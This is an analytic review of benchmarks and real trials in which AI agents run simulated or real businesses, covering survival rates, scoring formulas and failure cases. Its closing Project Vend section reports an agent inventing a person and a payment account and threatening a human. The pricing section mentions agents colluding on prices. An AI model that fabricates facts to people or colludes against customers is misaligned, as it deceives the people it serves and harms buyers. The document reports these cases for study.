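That conclusion is probably too strong. Investments in this company take a long time to pay back, and 50 days may be too short for a sensible plan to earn much. Keeping the $1 million and spending almost nothing could be close to the best available result for many managers. GPT-5.5's profit shows that a better result was possible. The profit is more impressive because GPT-5.5's best 500-day run showed a large loss at day 50, so it seems to have changed its approach to suit the deadline. Judging the other models would require knowing how the fixed rules performed over the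 same 50 days and how much money each model lost, since finishing with $990,000 would show a much better grasp of the situation than going bankrupt.

The last change was to the harness. Two models, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, acted less and did worse in these commercial harnesses. Chen and colleagues suspect that the harnesses' built-in instructions are the cause, because they prepare a model for programming rather than for managing a company.

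However, models that do more don't reliably manage better. In the June runs, GLM 5.1 averaged 51.5 turns a week, the most of any model, and went bankrupt in all three runs, while Opus 4.8 averaged 10.8 and never went bankrupt. A harness that makes a model stop too early may well hurt its performance, but the number of actions can't fully explain the results.

### Later models and a test with the same name

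The latest published scores for the 500-day start-up date from July 2026 and do not include GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon, the two models that led Vending-Bench 2 that autumn. Models of their generation might also beat NovaMind's fixed rules, but the vending results are only weak evidence for that, because running a vending machine never requires a large investment.

Newer scores under the name "CEO Bench" may come from a different test, which Weichsel (2026) introduced in September for Turing, an AI company. That test gives agents more than 1,100 files from the first year of an invented sleep-products brand, including accounts, contracts and internal messages, and sets them financial and operational tasks. The year is already over, so the agents complete work about the business rather than run it, and their decisions don't affect how it performs. Their scores cannot be compared with balances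 from the Princeton start-up.

### A start-up with deceptive clients

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a different kind of start-up for one simulated year. The company has $200,000 and, according to SuanNi's *How Top AI Models Survived a Year‑Long Virtual Startup Simulation*, eight employees. It earns money by completing contracts for clients, some of whom try to exploit it. The agent chooses the contracts and assigns the staff, whose productivity it has to infer from their work. Waiting costs money from the start because the company pays wages every month, and the wage bill grows.

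He and colleagues tested twelve models in April 2026, running each on three seeds. Only three models consistently finished with more than $200,000. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million, while GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million and cost an eleventh as much to run. Because these figures are averages, one lucky run affects them less than it affects Chen and colleagues' ranking.

One common mistake was working on too many contracts at once. Suppose the whole team needs ten days for each of two contracts, and both are due in 15 days. If the team does one after the other, it finishes the first on day 10 and the second on day 20, and misses one deadline. If it splits into two equal halves, it finishes both on day 20 and misses both deadlines. Accepting only one contract would avoid the problem.

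GLM-5 nearly won *YC-Bench*, yet GLM 5.1, a later version, went bankrupt in all three of its June runs at NovaMind. The different harnesses may explain some of the gap, but the tasks also differ. *YC-Bench* pays a company for finishing work it has already agreed to do, while NovaMind has to build a product and find its own customers before it earns anything, so a model can do well at the first and still run out of money at the second.

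## Allocating a large firm's money

NovaMind's agent had to manage with its first million dollars because the simulation has no investors. In EnterpriseArena, a test from March 2026, an agent acts as the finance chief of a consumer lender for 132 months, and its main decision is when to request outside funding. Only 16 percent of the models' runs reached the end without running out of cash, and the model that survived most often was a small one that requested funding repeatedly. In a second test, from June 2026, a model moves capital between a company's business units while four senior managers give it conflicting advice.

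### Eleven years as finance chief

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han et al., 2026) builds EnterpriseArena around a lender with $15 million in cash, no debt, and 5,000 borrowers with loans averaging $10,000. Growth can be dangerous for such a firm because each new loan uses cash immediately, while the interest arrives later.

The agent has to pay for most of its information. Each month it can make a limited number of tool calls to check the bank balance, open financial documents, forecast cash flow or look up market data, and each call takes $5,000 off its final score. It must then choose one action: request funding, close the books or pass. Closing the books settles the month's accounts and gives the agent an up-to-date view of the firm. The harness wipes the conversation every month, so the agent has to rely on its own notes.

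Investors and lenders can refuse a request. The chance of selling new shares is

$$p \times 0.75^{n}$$

where $p$ depends on the stock market that month and $n$ is the number of earlier successful share sales. If $p$ is 60 percent throughout, the firm has a 60 percent chance of its first sale, 45 percent of its second and 34 percent of its third. Lenders also become less willing as the firm's debt grows, and always refuse once debt reaches about 1.17 times equity.

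A successful request brings in 70 to 100 percent of the sum, one to six months later. If a firm has cash for three more months and $p$ is 60 percent, a first request has only a 30 percent chance of bringing money in time, since half of the possible delays are too long. The agent therefore has to ask well before it needs the money.

The economy follows real monthly figures from January 2015 to December 2025, with the dates hidden so that models can't rely on their memory of events such as Covid-19. Conditions are good at first, turn bad around months 40 to 60 and later recover. Every run goes through the same cycle, and only the firm's own figures, such as its margins and customer growth, vary at random.

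### Borrowed money in the score

A run scores zero if cash ever falls below zero. Otherwise the score is

$$5 \times \text{revenue in the last 12 months} + \text{cash} - \$5{,}000 \times \text{tool uses}$$

The next table applies this to two invented lenders that run the same business equally well. One has raised $50 million more than the other and left it in the bank.

| | Raised $30 million | Raised $80 million |
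|---|---:|---:|
| Five times final revenue of $3 million | $15.0 million | $15.0 million |
| Cash at the end | $20.0 million | $70.0 million |
| 300 tool uses | −$1.5 million | −$1.5 million |
| **Score** | **$33.5 million** | **$83.5 million** |

The second firm scores $50 million more because the formula doesn't subtract the debt it owes lenders or the larger share of the company it has given investors. Under the published rules, the size of a request also doesn't affect its chance of success, so asking for a lot of money is a good way to score highly.

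Information, however, is cheap. Using five tools every month for all 132 months would cost an agent $3.3 million, which is little compared with the scores of the firms that did well, while gathering information too rarely can ruin the whole run.

### Who lasted 132 months

Han and colleagues tested eleven models, and two finance professionals played the same simulation. The amounts below are averages in millions of dollars.

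| Player | Runs that survived | Months survived | Money raised | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two finance experts | 100% | 131 | 207.1 | 152.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 117 | 92.4 | 78.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 96 | 61.9 | 26.1 |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 69 | 73.0 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 69 | 25.9 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20% | 68 | 26.7 | 16.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 63 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
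| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 50 | 9.1 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0% | 50 | 11.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 43 | 1.7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0% | 43 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 38 | 0 | 0 |

The percentages rest on about five runs per model. Five runs can't produce Gemini's 50 percent, and its figures fit just two runs, one of which failed. Models that survived only one run in five could still do very well in that run. GLM-5 was unreliable, but its one surviving run was worth about $146 million, close to the experts' average. Its other four runs counted as zero, which brought its average down to $29.2 million.

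The experts finished with $71.4 million more cash than Qwen3.5-9B, which accounts for nearly all of the $73.4 million gap in their scores. Their lead therefore has less to do with running a better lender than it appears. Judging by the spread of their results, the two experts followed very different plans. One borrowed about $152 million and the other borrowed nothing, and both survived easily.

These two people may have had an advantage over the models. Han and colleagues describe them the same way as the experts who checked the simulator's accounts, with more than eight and more than fourteen years in finance. If they were the same people, then unlike the models, they had studied how the simulator worked before playing.

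A revised version of the paper extends the test to 23 models and four harnesses. The results were almost the same, with 15.4 percent of runs surviving and larger models still not reliably doing better. The low survival rate is therefore not limited to the first eleven models or to one harness.

### How GPT-5.4 and the larger Qwen ran out of cash

GPT-5.4 began one run well. It found in the accounts that the lender had earned only $170,000 in operating cash over the past year, while loan growth had used $52.1 million. It concluded that the lender would soon need to slow its growth or raise capital to survive. Then it ran a forecast, which showed cash rising from $15 million to $30.6 million within a year, and concluded that the lender didn't need to raise money.

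The forecast was roughly right about the direction, and cash peaked at $40.3 million in month 24. But GPT-5.4 treated a one-year forecast as if it held indefinitely and passed month after month, often without checking any information. Near the end it was quoting old balances, though checking the bank balance would have cost $5,000. In month 57 it wrote that cash was healthy at $10.66 million when the firm had $6.3 million. In month 58 it wrote $6.3 million when the firm had $550,000, and the firm went bankrupt the next month.

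GPT-5.4 also tried to avoid debt and diluting the shareholders (shrinking their stake by selling new shares). A real finance chief should care about both. The score gives no credit for avoiding either, but the firm went bankrupt anyway, so these concerns help explain the model's reluctance but do little to justify it.

Qwen3.5-397B failed in one run despite doing far more analysis. It ran 45 cash forecasts in 34 months, often to test faster growth, but never opened the financial documents, even as the loan book shrank. It requested funding in month 33, with $261,000 left, and the firm ran out of cash before any could arrive.

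Both models had identified early on that lending uses up cash before it earns any. *Procedural Graphs* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which also uses EnterpriseArena, proposes reminding an agent of the right procedure at each step. In one example, the reminder is to request money early if forecast cash falls below a safety buffer, to allow for the delay. Such a reminder might have helped the larger Qwen in its last months, but it would have helped GPT-5.4 only if something also made the model run a new forecast.

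Many failures occurred around months 40 to 60. Han and colleagues attribute them to models not preparing for the downturn, which is only part of the explanation. Llama 3.3 70B never asked for money and lasted 38 months on average, so the firm tends to run out of money at about that time if nobody funds it. Moving the downturn to a different year would show how many of the failures it caused.

### Why the small Qwen survived

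Qwen3.5-9B, which has about 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), survived four of its five runs, while its larger relative, with 397 billion, survived one of five. If the two models were equally good and five of their ten runs survived, the smaller one would have at least four of those five surviving runs about one time in ten by chance. The results are therefore weak evidence that it is better than the larger model, though its lead over the whole field is harder to dismiss.

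Passivity does not explain its survival, because the most passive models failed. GPT-5.4 passed in 99 percent of months and Qwen3.5-9B in 58 percent. The small Qwen also closed its books more often than any other model, although Claude Haiku 4.5 did so nearly as often and survived only once. What sets the small Qwen apart most clearly is how it raised money. The averages imply roughly the following for each run:

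| Player | Requests | Granted | Average amount granted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Finance experts | 4 or 5 | 3 | $69 million |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16 | 4 | $24 million |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 4 | $6 million |

Llama 3 8B requested money nearly as often as the small Qwen and got as many approvals, but the sums were too small to carry the firm through a bad period. The small Qwen's were larger. A refusal uses up only that month's action, so an agent can be refused many times without serious harm.

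Qwen may have built the cash buffer that saved the firm by pursuing growth, without foreseeing the downturn. At the start it judged the risk to be low, as GPT-5.4 did. It made its first request by month 3 because the loan book was shrinking and it wanted to grow "aggressively", and it didn't mention a coming downturn. The experts' approach looks more like a judgement about timing, since they asked less often and succeeded three times out of four, compared with about one in four for Qwen.

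Survival in this test thus reflects a willingness to act more than foresight. Testing a fixed script that requests a large sum every few months, regardless of the accounts, would show how much judgement the task needs. If the script survived as often as the small Qwen, the model's analysis probably contributed little to its survival.

### Four advisers and one budget

In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how a model allocates a company's capital when its senior managers disagree. Their test is also called CEO-Bench, but it is unrelated to the Princeton start-up. The model receives figures on each business unit, limits on what it may move, the company's past decisions and recommendations from four managers. The finance chief worries about cash and debt, the technology chief about what a unit can absorb, the operations chief about disruption, and the marketing chief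 about missing a growing market. The model then decides how much capital to move and between which units.

The test has 13 scenarios across seven invented companies, with up to three rounds each company. One model handles all the viewpoints in a single pass, so the advisers can't argue back or keep anything from the chief executive.

No company earns or loses money as a result of the model's plan. A program grades the decision itself with fixed rules that Dai and colleagues wrote, and neither human experts nor another language model judge the answers. The grade has four equally weighted layers:

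- Plan validity checks whether the sums add up and the plan respects the limits, such as a minimum share for each unit. It also covers whether the money goes to suitable units.
- Role integration measures whether the plan respects the advisers' warnings, balances at least three of their views and explains its priorities.
- Conditional boldness compares the share of capital moved with a range that the designers considered right for the company's situation.
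- History-sensitive judgement takes off points for repeatedly overfunding a unit that can't absorb the money or starving one that needs stable support. A justified change of course earns points.

The first layer is mostly arithmetic, but the others depend on the designers' opinions about good management. EnterpriseArena also scores by formula, but its formula uses the results of the decisions. In Dai and colleagues' test, a plan that would have ruined the company can score well if it falls within the approved range. A model can also raise its score slightly through its written explanation, for example by referring to earlier decisions, which earns up to five points.

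| Model | Validity | Integration | Boldness | History | Reported overall score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4 27B | 93 | 78 | 70 | 72 | 73.86 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 91 | 81 | 68 | 74 | 71.90 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86 | 74 | 61 | 67 | 67.17 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 82 | 69 | 63 | 65 | 65.82 |
| Nemotron 9B | 79 | 66 | 58 | 62 | 63.87 |

The overall scores do not match the stated formula. Averaging the four layer scores gives 78.25 for Gemma and 78.5 for GPT-OSS, which would put GPT-OSS first. Each model also played each scenario only once, so the order of the top two is unreliable. Still, all five models produced valid plans more easily than well-judged ones. All five were small or already dated by June 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models.

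### Capture, caution and forgetting

Two scenarios show how differently the models fail. Company C3 has a unit in a fast-growing market, but it has heavy debt and only 8.2 months of cash. The marketing chief wants to move 20 to 25 percent of the capital to take advantage of the growth, while the finance chief warns that a large shift could lead lenders to review their loans. Company C7 has spent earlier rounds funding a growth unit whose market has just shrunk by 35 percent, so it needs to change course.

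| Model | Capital moved at C3 | Score | Capital moved at C7 | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4 27B | 14% | 82 | 11% | 71 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 12% | 85 | 15% | 79 |
| Qwen-Plus | 7% | 68 | 22% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21% | 54 | 3% | 35 |
| Nemotron 9B | 6% | 61 | 19% | 82 |

At C3, Claude 3.5 Haiku adopted the marketing chief's view almost entirely, which Dai and colleagues call single-advisor capture. They point out that the plan ignored the finance chief's warning and the technology chief's limit on what the unit could absorb, which was 6 percentage points unless the company built more infrastructure first. But Gemma's plan moved 14 percent into the same unit and scored 82, so the score evidently depended more on the designers' range than on the technology chief's limit.

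Qwen-Plus and Nemotron made the opposite mistake at C3 and moved too little capital, though their cautious plans still beat Claude's bold one. Moving too little was the most common fault in the test, flagged in 21 of 65 plans. Part of the reason is that the rules give a larger penalty for moving too little in a company that needs to change than for moving too much in one that needs stability. Dai and colleagues base this on research by the consultancy McKinsey, which found that companies that moved more of their capital over a decade created more value. But healthy companies may find it easier to move capital, so the finding doesn't prove that a cautious plan is a bad one.

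Forgetting means treating each round as a new problem. For example, a model might give a unit 10 percent more capital in one round, take it back in the next and restore it in the third, so that the unit hires, dismisses and rehires the same staff. Dai and colleagues report such reversals in Nemotron and Claude 3.5 Haiku, even though the prompt listed the earlier decisions. The evidence is limited because only six of the 13 scenarios come after a company's first round. Claude's worst result, at C7, came from holding on to an earlier investment rather than forgetting it.

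### Whether listening makes a model timid

Dai and colleagues conclude that models that engage more with conflicting advice act less decisively. This is plausible because three of the four advisers mostly warn against moving too much, so a model that takes every objection seriously has more reasons to hold back. Compromise works well at C3, where both sides have a point. At C7 the evidence is clearer, and Qwen-Plus scored highest by moving 22 percent with little hesitation.

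The published numbers give this conclusion little support. The two models with the best integration scores also have the two best boldness scores, and the two measures have a correlation of about 0.86 across all five models. But a high boldness score means the amount was well judged, not necessarily large, so it can't settle the question. The amounts moved in the two scenarios are more direct evidence. GPT-OSS and Gemma moved between 11 and 15 percent both times, while the other three moved very little in one scenario and a lot in the other. All five averaged between 12 and 14.5 percent. Listening to more advisers seems to go with moderate moves here, rather than with moving less overall.

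The grading may also explain part of the link. Respecting the advisers' warnings makes up 40 percent of the integration score, and the easiest way to respect a warning against moving too much capital is to move less. A better test would give the same model the same company twice, once with the four recommendations and once with only the underlying facts, and compare how much capital it moved each time.

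## Companies run by models in one market

The consumer lender and the companies in the capital-allocation test had no rivals who could take their customers. *CEO Arena* (September 2026) has eight companies compete for the same customers for 500 days, and replaces one manager at a time to see what changes. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol made money almost every time, while five of the other six models lost money on average. *Business Arena* (August 2026) has each model run a trading shop among 60 programmed sellers and traces the model's gains and losses to single decisions.

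### How one company's price changes another's sales

The companies in CEO Arena sell the same three products, which start at $40, $75 and $135. Each company begins with $500,000 in cash and stock that would fetch $16,000 in a clearance sale. Once a week its manager can change prices, stock levels, capacity and spending on advertising, product development and support. The score is the company's cash plus the clearance value of its stock on day 500, minus the $516,000 it started with.

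Each potential customer compares everything on offer and may also buy nothing. The simulator gives every offer an appeal $v$, which rises with quality, service and advertising and falls with price. The chance that a customer picks offer $i$ is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{v_i}}{e^{v_0} + \sum_k e^{v_k}}$$

where $v_0$ is the appeal of buying nothing and the sum covers all the offers. Every company's offers appear in the bottom line, so a better offer from one company lowers the sales of all the others.

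The next table applies this to eight identical companies that sell only the $75 product, which costs them $48. About 300 mainstream customers come to the market each day. The table uses the simulator's price sensitivity for these customers and assumes that half of them buy nothing at $75.

| Prices | Company | Units sold a day | Daily profit before overheads |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| All charge $75 | Each one | 18.8 | $506 |
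| One cuts to $70 | The one that cuts | 24.2 | $533 |
| One cuts to $70 | Each of its rivals | 18.4 | $496 |
| All charge $70 | Each one | 21.3 | $469 |

A company that cuts its price earns more as long as no other company does the same. If all eight cut, each earns less than it did at $75, and a company that alone kept its price at $75 would earn even less, about $445.

Product quality enters the same formula. The first $20,000 or so spent on developing this product makes it as attractive to mainstream customers as a $5 price cut. The price cut costs about $121 a day on 24 sales, so development becomes cheaper after five and a half months, if the company has that long left and its rivals don't improve their own products. Companies also compete for limited attention through advertising, and when one runs out of stock, about three-quarters of the customers it cannot serve look elsewhere.

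The managers can see one another's prices but cannot exchange messages, so they cannot agree on prices as the vending-machine agents did. Doubao Seed 1.8, a ByteDance model, repeatedly copied DeepSeek V4 Pro's prices. In one market it matched DeepSeek's list prices of $72 and $130, then took $5 and $10 off. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), which covers only pricing, found that prices among competing models came close to the monopoly level under some set-ups and fell to the competitive level under others. CEO Arena's results may therefore depend on what its harness shows the managers.

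### Replacing one manager at a time

A company's profit in a shared market reflects its rivals' skill as well as its own manager's. To separate the two, the researchers added a ninth manager that follows fixed rules. Each market has room for eight, so there are nine possible line-ups, each leaving one manager out. Running each line-up with three seeds gives 27 markets and 216 company results, or 24 for each manager.

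To judge GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, the researchers compare the market in which all eight models compete with one in which the rule-based manager runs Sol's company. Both markets use the same seed, and the other seven models keep their own companies. The manager has to take over Sol's company in particular because each company has its own random events, and because the simulator processes companies in a fixed order, which can matter when goods or capacity are scarce.

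*CoffeeBench* handles rivals more simply. The tested model runs one coffee roaster, and a fixed background model runs the other five firms. Every tested model therefore faces the same opponents, but none is tested against more than one kind.

The comparison yields two figures, the difference for the company itself and the difference for its seven rivals. These are the averages over the three seeds:

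| Difference from having the rule-based manager in the same seat | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---:|---:|
| Own company | +$116,000 | +$132,000 |
| Seven rivals combined | +$350,000 | −$221,000 |
| Whole market | +$467,000 | −$90,000 |

Sol improved its own company slightly more than Astra did, but Sol's rivals ended up poorer. Sol advertised more than twice as much and sold more units. Its rivals lost $1.07 million in revenue and reduced their spending by only $0.88 million. Astra's rivals lost a total of $437,000 in revenue but reduced their spending by $793,000, so they finished better off.

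The evidence that Astra helps its competitors is weak. In one seed, the researchers also compared its effect with that of a manager that takes no action, and by that measure Astra's rivals lost $152,000. Across the 56 possible pairings of a model with a rival it might affect, the average effect was larger than its usual variation from run to run in only four. The figures for a manager's own company are more reliable than those for its rivals.

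### Who made money

A company that survives makes 72 weekly decisions. The third column of the next table gives the share of those decisions that a manager could not make because its company had gone bankrupt. The last column gives the share of the remaining decisions that it failed to submit properly.

| Manager | Average gain or loss | Decisions lost to bankruptcy | Decisions not submitted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
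| GPT-6 Astra | $116,940 | 0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $98,440 | 0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $8,040 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Fixed rules | −$47,300 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$114,500 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$119,790 | 0% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,330 | 10.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,360 | 2.8% | 24.2% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$434,880 | 13.4% | 6.3% |

Astra made money in all 24 of its markets and Sol in 23. Qwen had a small average gain but often lost money, and it made a profit in only 11 markets. When the researchers ran one seed three times, Astra came first and Doubao last every time, while Qwen's average ranged from a loss of $52,000 to a gain of $26,000.

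A company can lose money in this market without being badly managed. Even the smallest company pays $400 a day in overheads, or $200,000 over the 500-day run, so the fixed rules earned back most of that. But the starting cash would cover those overheads for 1,250 days, so companies that went bankrupt did so because of what their managers chose to spend.

The fixed rules keep the opening prices, hold modest stocks and spend $175 a day on development, advertising and service, mostly for mainstream customers. The researchers chose them from 24 versions by testing them against eight other rule-based companies. On new seeds against the same kind of opponents, they earned an average of $79,496. Against language models they lost $47,300, although those markets had one company fewer and should, if anything, have been easier. The fixed rules that did so well at NovaMind had no other managers to compete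 against.

### Bad decisions and missing ones

Each week a manager has at most 32 replies, an hour of working time and a limited amount of text to make its decision. If it does not submit one within these limits, last week's prices and budgets stay in force. A model can therefore lose money because it manages badly or because it fails to submit a decision.

DeepSeek V4 Pro submitted every decision correctly and still lost heavily. In one market, on day 35, it set development spending at $75,000 a day and advertising at $63,450 a day, with $339,000 in the bank. The company was bankrupt on day 38, four days before the model could have changed the budgets. The tools take amounts in cents, so the model may have mistakenly made its budgets a hundred times too large. Budgets of $750 and $634.50 would have been unremarkable. Doubao made a similar mistake with stock. On day 105 it raised its target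 for two products to 10,000 units each, although a company with basic capacity can deliver only 60 units a day. The next day the company spent $469,372 on goods, leaving it with $57 in cash, and it went bankrupt within the week.

Claude Sonnet 5 is harder to judge because it failed to submit almost a quarter of its decisions. When the researchers replayed one seed with changes to how the harness handled unfinished weeks, its failure rate fell to 9 percent, and its average loss fell to $186,000, from $318,000 in the first play of that seed. Missed decisions may well have made its results worse, but it came eighth out of nine both times.

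The researchers also replaced each model in turn with a manager that takes no action, running each replacement once, on one seed. Its company keeps trading at its opening prices and restocks automatically, but never advertises or improves anything. Six of the eight models did better than the inactive manager, by between $39,000 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) and $246,000 (Sol). Sonnet did $132,000 worse and Doubao $338,000 worse. The fixed rules, a small plan that never changes, beat inaction by roughly $100,000 or more in every model's place.

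### A trading shop with real product listings

Yijun Pan and colleagues at Alibaba built *Business Arena* from real listings on Alibaba.com, the company's wholesale site. A model starts with $80,000, buys from 831 suppliers and sells to businesses in several countries. The run lasts 30 simulated days, which represent a year with its seasons and holidays. The 60 other sellers can react to the model's prices, but they never change strategy. Some, for example, aim for 95 percent of the median competitor's price, and others add a fixed markup to their costs.

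The score is final net worth, which counts unsold stock at 85 percent of its cost and subtracts debts. Pan and colleagues ran each of 15 models ten times in the same simulated world. The table shows some of these models, along with two programs that human experts designed and an idle shop that pays only its fixed costs of $200 a day.

| Manager | Average final net worth | Runs that kept the $80,000 | Average fines |
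|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best expert program | $436,195 | — | $0 |
| Second-best expert program | about $260,000 | — | $0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $188,488 | 9 of 10 | $2,900 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $168,867 | 10 of 10 | under $100 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $164,204 | 10 of 10 | $0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $93,946 | 4 of 10 | $6,200 |
| Idle shop (calculated) | $74,000 | — | $0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $40,804 | 1 of 10 | $39,650 |
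| MiniMax M2.5 | $20,856 | 0 of 10 | $51,750 |

The best model finished with nine times as much money as the worst. Six of the 15 models averaged less than an idle shop would have kept, and just over half of all runs lost money. The order of the top three is uncertain because their results varied a lot from run to run.

The expert programs used only information that the models could also see. Of the six that Pan and colleagues describe in detail, two beat every model's average, and the other four finished between $127,000 and $170,000. Nobody played the game by hand, and the designers knew how the simulator worked, so $436,195 was possible in this market but is not an estimate of what a human shopkeeper would have earned.

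The winning program estimated demand for each product in each country, revised its estimates as sales came in and put the proceeds into new stock. It used its starting capital about three times over, compared with twice for Gemini, and bought 52 different products to Gemini's seven. Variety alone does not explain the gap, since another program bought 48 products and ended with only $127,000. The four weaker programs reinvested much less than the top two.

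### Tracing a loss to one decision

The simulator records every purchase, shipment, customer message and payment, so the researchers can trace the money from a sale back to the actions that led to it. For each order, they compare the price with the full cost, including the supplier's price, freight, tariffs and selling fees. They credit or blame sourcing decisions for the goods bought, pricing decisions for the margin, and replies to customers for the orders won or lost. Recovery means getting money out of a bad position, as GPT-5.5 did in one run. On day 19 it had no cash and about $90,000 tied up in stock, so it sold off the slow products, stopped advertising and raised prices to cover its costs. It kept its starting capital in all ten of its runs.

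This method can separate good decisions from bad ones within one run. Gemini 3.5 Flash calculated the full cost of sending one product to Brazil and made a 31.5 percent margin. It underestimated the delivery cost of another product and made a margin of −37 percent, spending $137 for every $100 it took in.

The most expensive mistake that Pan and colleagues trace involves permits. Some products need a certificate before a shop may sell them in a particular country. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro sold without one and received an explicit warning. It reasoned that it needed to fix the missing certificate, but it never used the tool for checking the rules or the one for applying. The fine for the $k$-th illegal sale is

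$$F_k = \max(\$500,\ 0.15 \times \text{order value}) \times \min(k, 5)$$

For small orders the first illegal sale therefore costs $500, the second $1,000, and every sale from the fifth onwards $2,500. DeepSeek made 34 of them:

$$\$500 + \$1{,}000 + \$1{,}500 + \$2{,}000 + 30 \times \$2{,}500 = \$80{,}000$$

That equals the shop's entire starting capital. Stopping after the first warning would have limited the fine to $500. GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same kind of requirement, applied for the certificate, checked that it had arrived and only then reopened its American listings. Bansal and colleagues also found a gap between diagnosing a problem and acting on it.

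Fines also account for much of the ninefold spread. Adding back the average fines shrinks the gap between the best and worst models to about threefold and puts the six weakest within about $8,000 of the idle shop. This adjustment is rough, since the illegal sales also affected the shop's income, but it suggests that the weakest models gained little from trading and lost most of their money by breaking the rules.

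Good customer service was worth little. Claude Opus 4.8 turned 84 percent of the inquiries it answered into sales, the highest share of any model, but came seventh. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came first, converted 57 percent. Pan and colleagues checked the value of such skills by comparing programs that differed in only one habit. Ignoring customers' questions cost a shop about $4,000. Pricing mattered far more. A program that priced sensibly finished with $144,069, while one that always charged a very high markup finished with $93,806. A program that sold close to the purchase price finished with $35,697, even though it won 573 orders against 48 for the expensive shop.

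### Rivals that adapt and losses with a cause

Tracing the money shows what followed a decision, but not what would have happened otherwise. If Gemini 3.5 Flash had charged enough to cover delivery, the customer might have bought elsewhere. *Business Arena* can test this by saving the whole market, including the model's memory and files, and restarting it with a different decision.

Pan and colleagues used this feature to help Qwen 3.8 Max. At regular intervals, they tried several continuations and kept the two most promising. Choosing every five days led to a final $108,878, while choosing every day led to $93,111, about the same as the best of six ordinary runs. They take this as a sign that the shop that looks best after one day is often not the best in the end. That is likely in a business where goods take time to sell, but the $16,000 difference comes from one search of each kind, and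 the same model's ordinary results typically varied by about $51,000.

In CEO Arena, by contrast, rivals change their plans, so it can show that a manager's profit partly depends on who else is in the market. Its explanations of why a company won or lost are less certain, because all the managers keep adapting after any one decision. For example, when Sonnet spent more on development in markets with Sol, it may have been responding to Sol, to a third company or to its own falling sales.

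Both rankings could change under a different test. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), another simulation of an online business from August, ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro last of its eight proprietary models, with two bankruptcies in five runs, although it led *Business Arena*. GPT-5.6 Sol came first in *E-Commerce Bench* and second in the other two tests, so there is much stronger evidence that it can run a simulated trading company than that Gemini can. A stronger test would be to save the eight-company market just before a price cut and restart it several times with and without the cut, while all the rivals could still respond.

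## Real shops run by models

GPT-5.6 Sol made its trading profits from simulated customers. Since 2025 Andon Labs, which built the vending simulations, has also put agents in charge of shops with real goods, customers and money. The first, a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, lost money at first but later mostly made a profit. A boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm both opened in April 2026, but neither had made a profit by that autumn.

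### A fridge in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the office shop for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and talked to customers over Slack. Almost all the customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

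The shop had real customers, but Andon Labs acted as its wholesaler without telling the agent, because the email tool could not send messages to the outside world. Andon Labs' staff also stocked the fridge.

Claudius did parts of the job well. It quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch chocolate milk, and began taking pre-orders when a customer suggested it. But it missed easy profits. One customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. Six cans cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the same drink was free in the staff fridge next to the shop. For a while it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

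The worst loss came from tungsten cubes. An employee asked for one as a joke, others joined in, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It then bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. It also gave discount codes to people who pressed for them and gave a few customers goods for free, including a cube.

One of Claudius's discounts gave Anthropic employees 25 percent off. A drink that costs the shop $2 and sells for $2.50 earns 50 cents at full price but loses about 12 cents with the discount. When an employee pointed out that 99 percent of the customers qualified, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

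On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with a woman named Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee told it that no such person existed, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and it sent a series of emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which security explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

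Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business, but it expected better tools and instructions to fix many of the failures. It tested this expectation in the second phase.

### An agent with an agent for a boss

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported on phase two in December. By then, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 had replaced the older model. Claudius now had customer records, a web browser, reminders and an inventory system that showed what it had paid for each item. Claudius could also collect payment before ordering. The business had added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

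Across all locations combined, loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by the later part of the phase. Anthropic does not say whether these profits account for the cost of running the models or the hours people spent helping them. The results are good evidence that Claudius had learned to sell goods for more than it paid, but weaker evidence that the shop could have covered all its costs.

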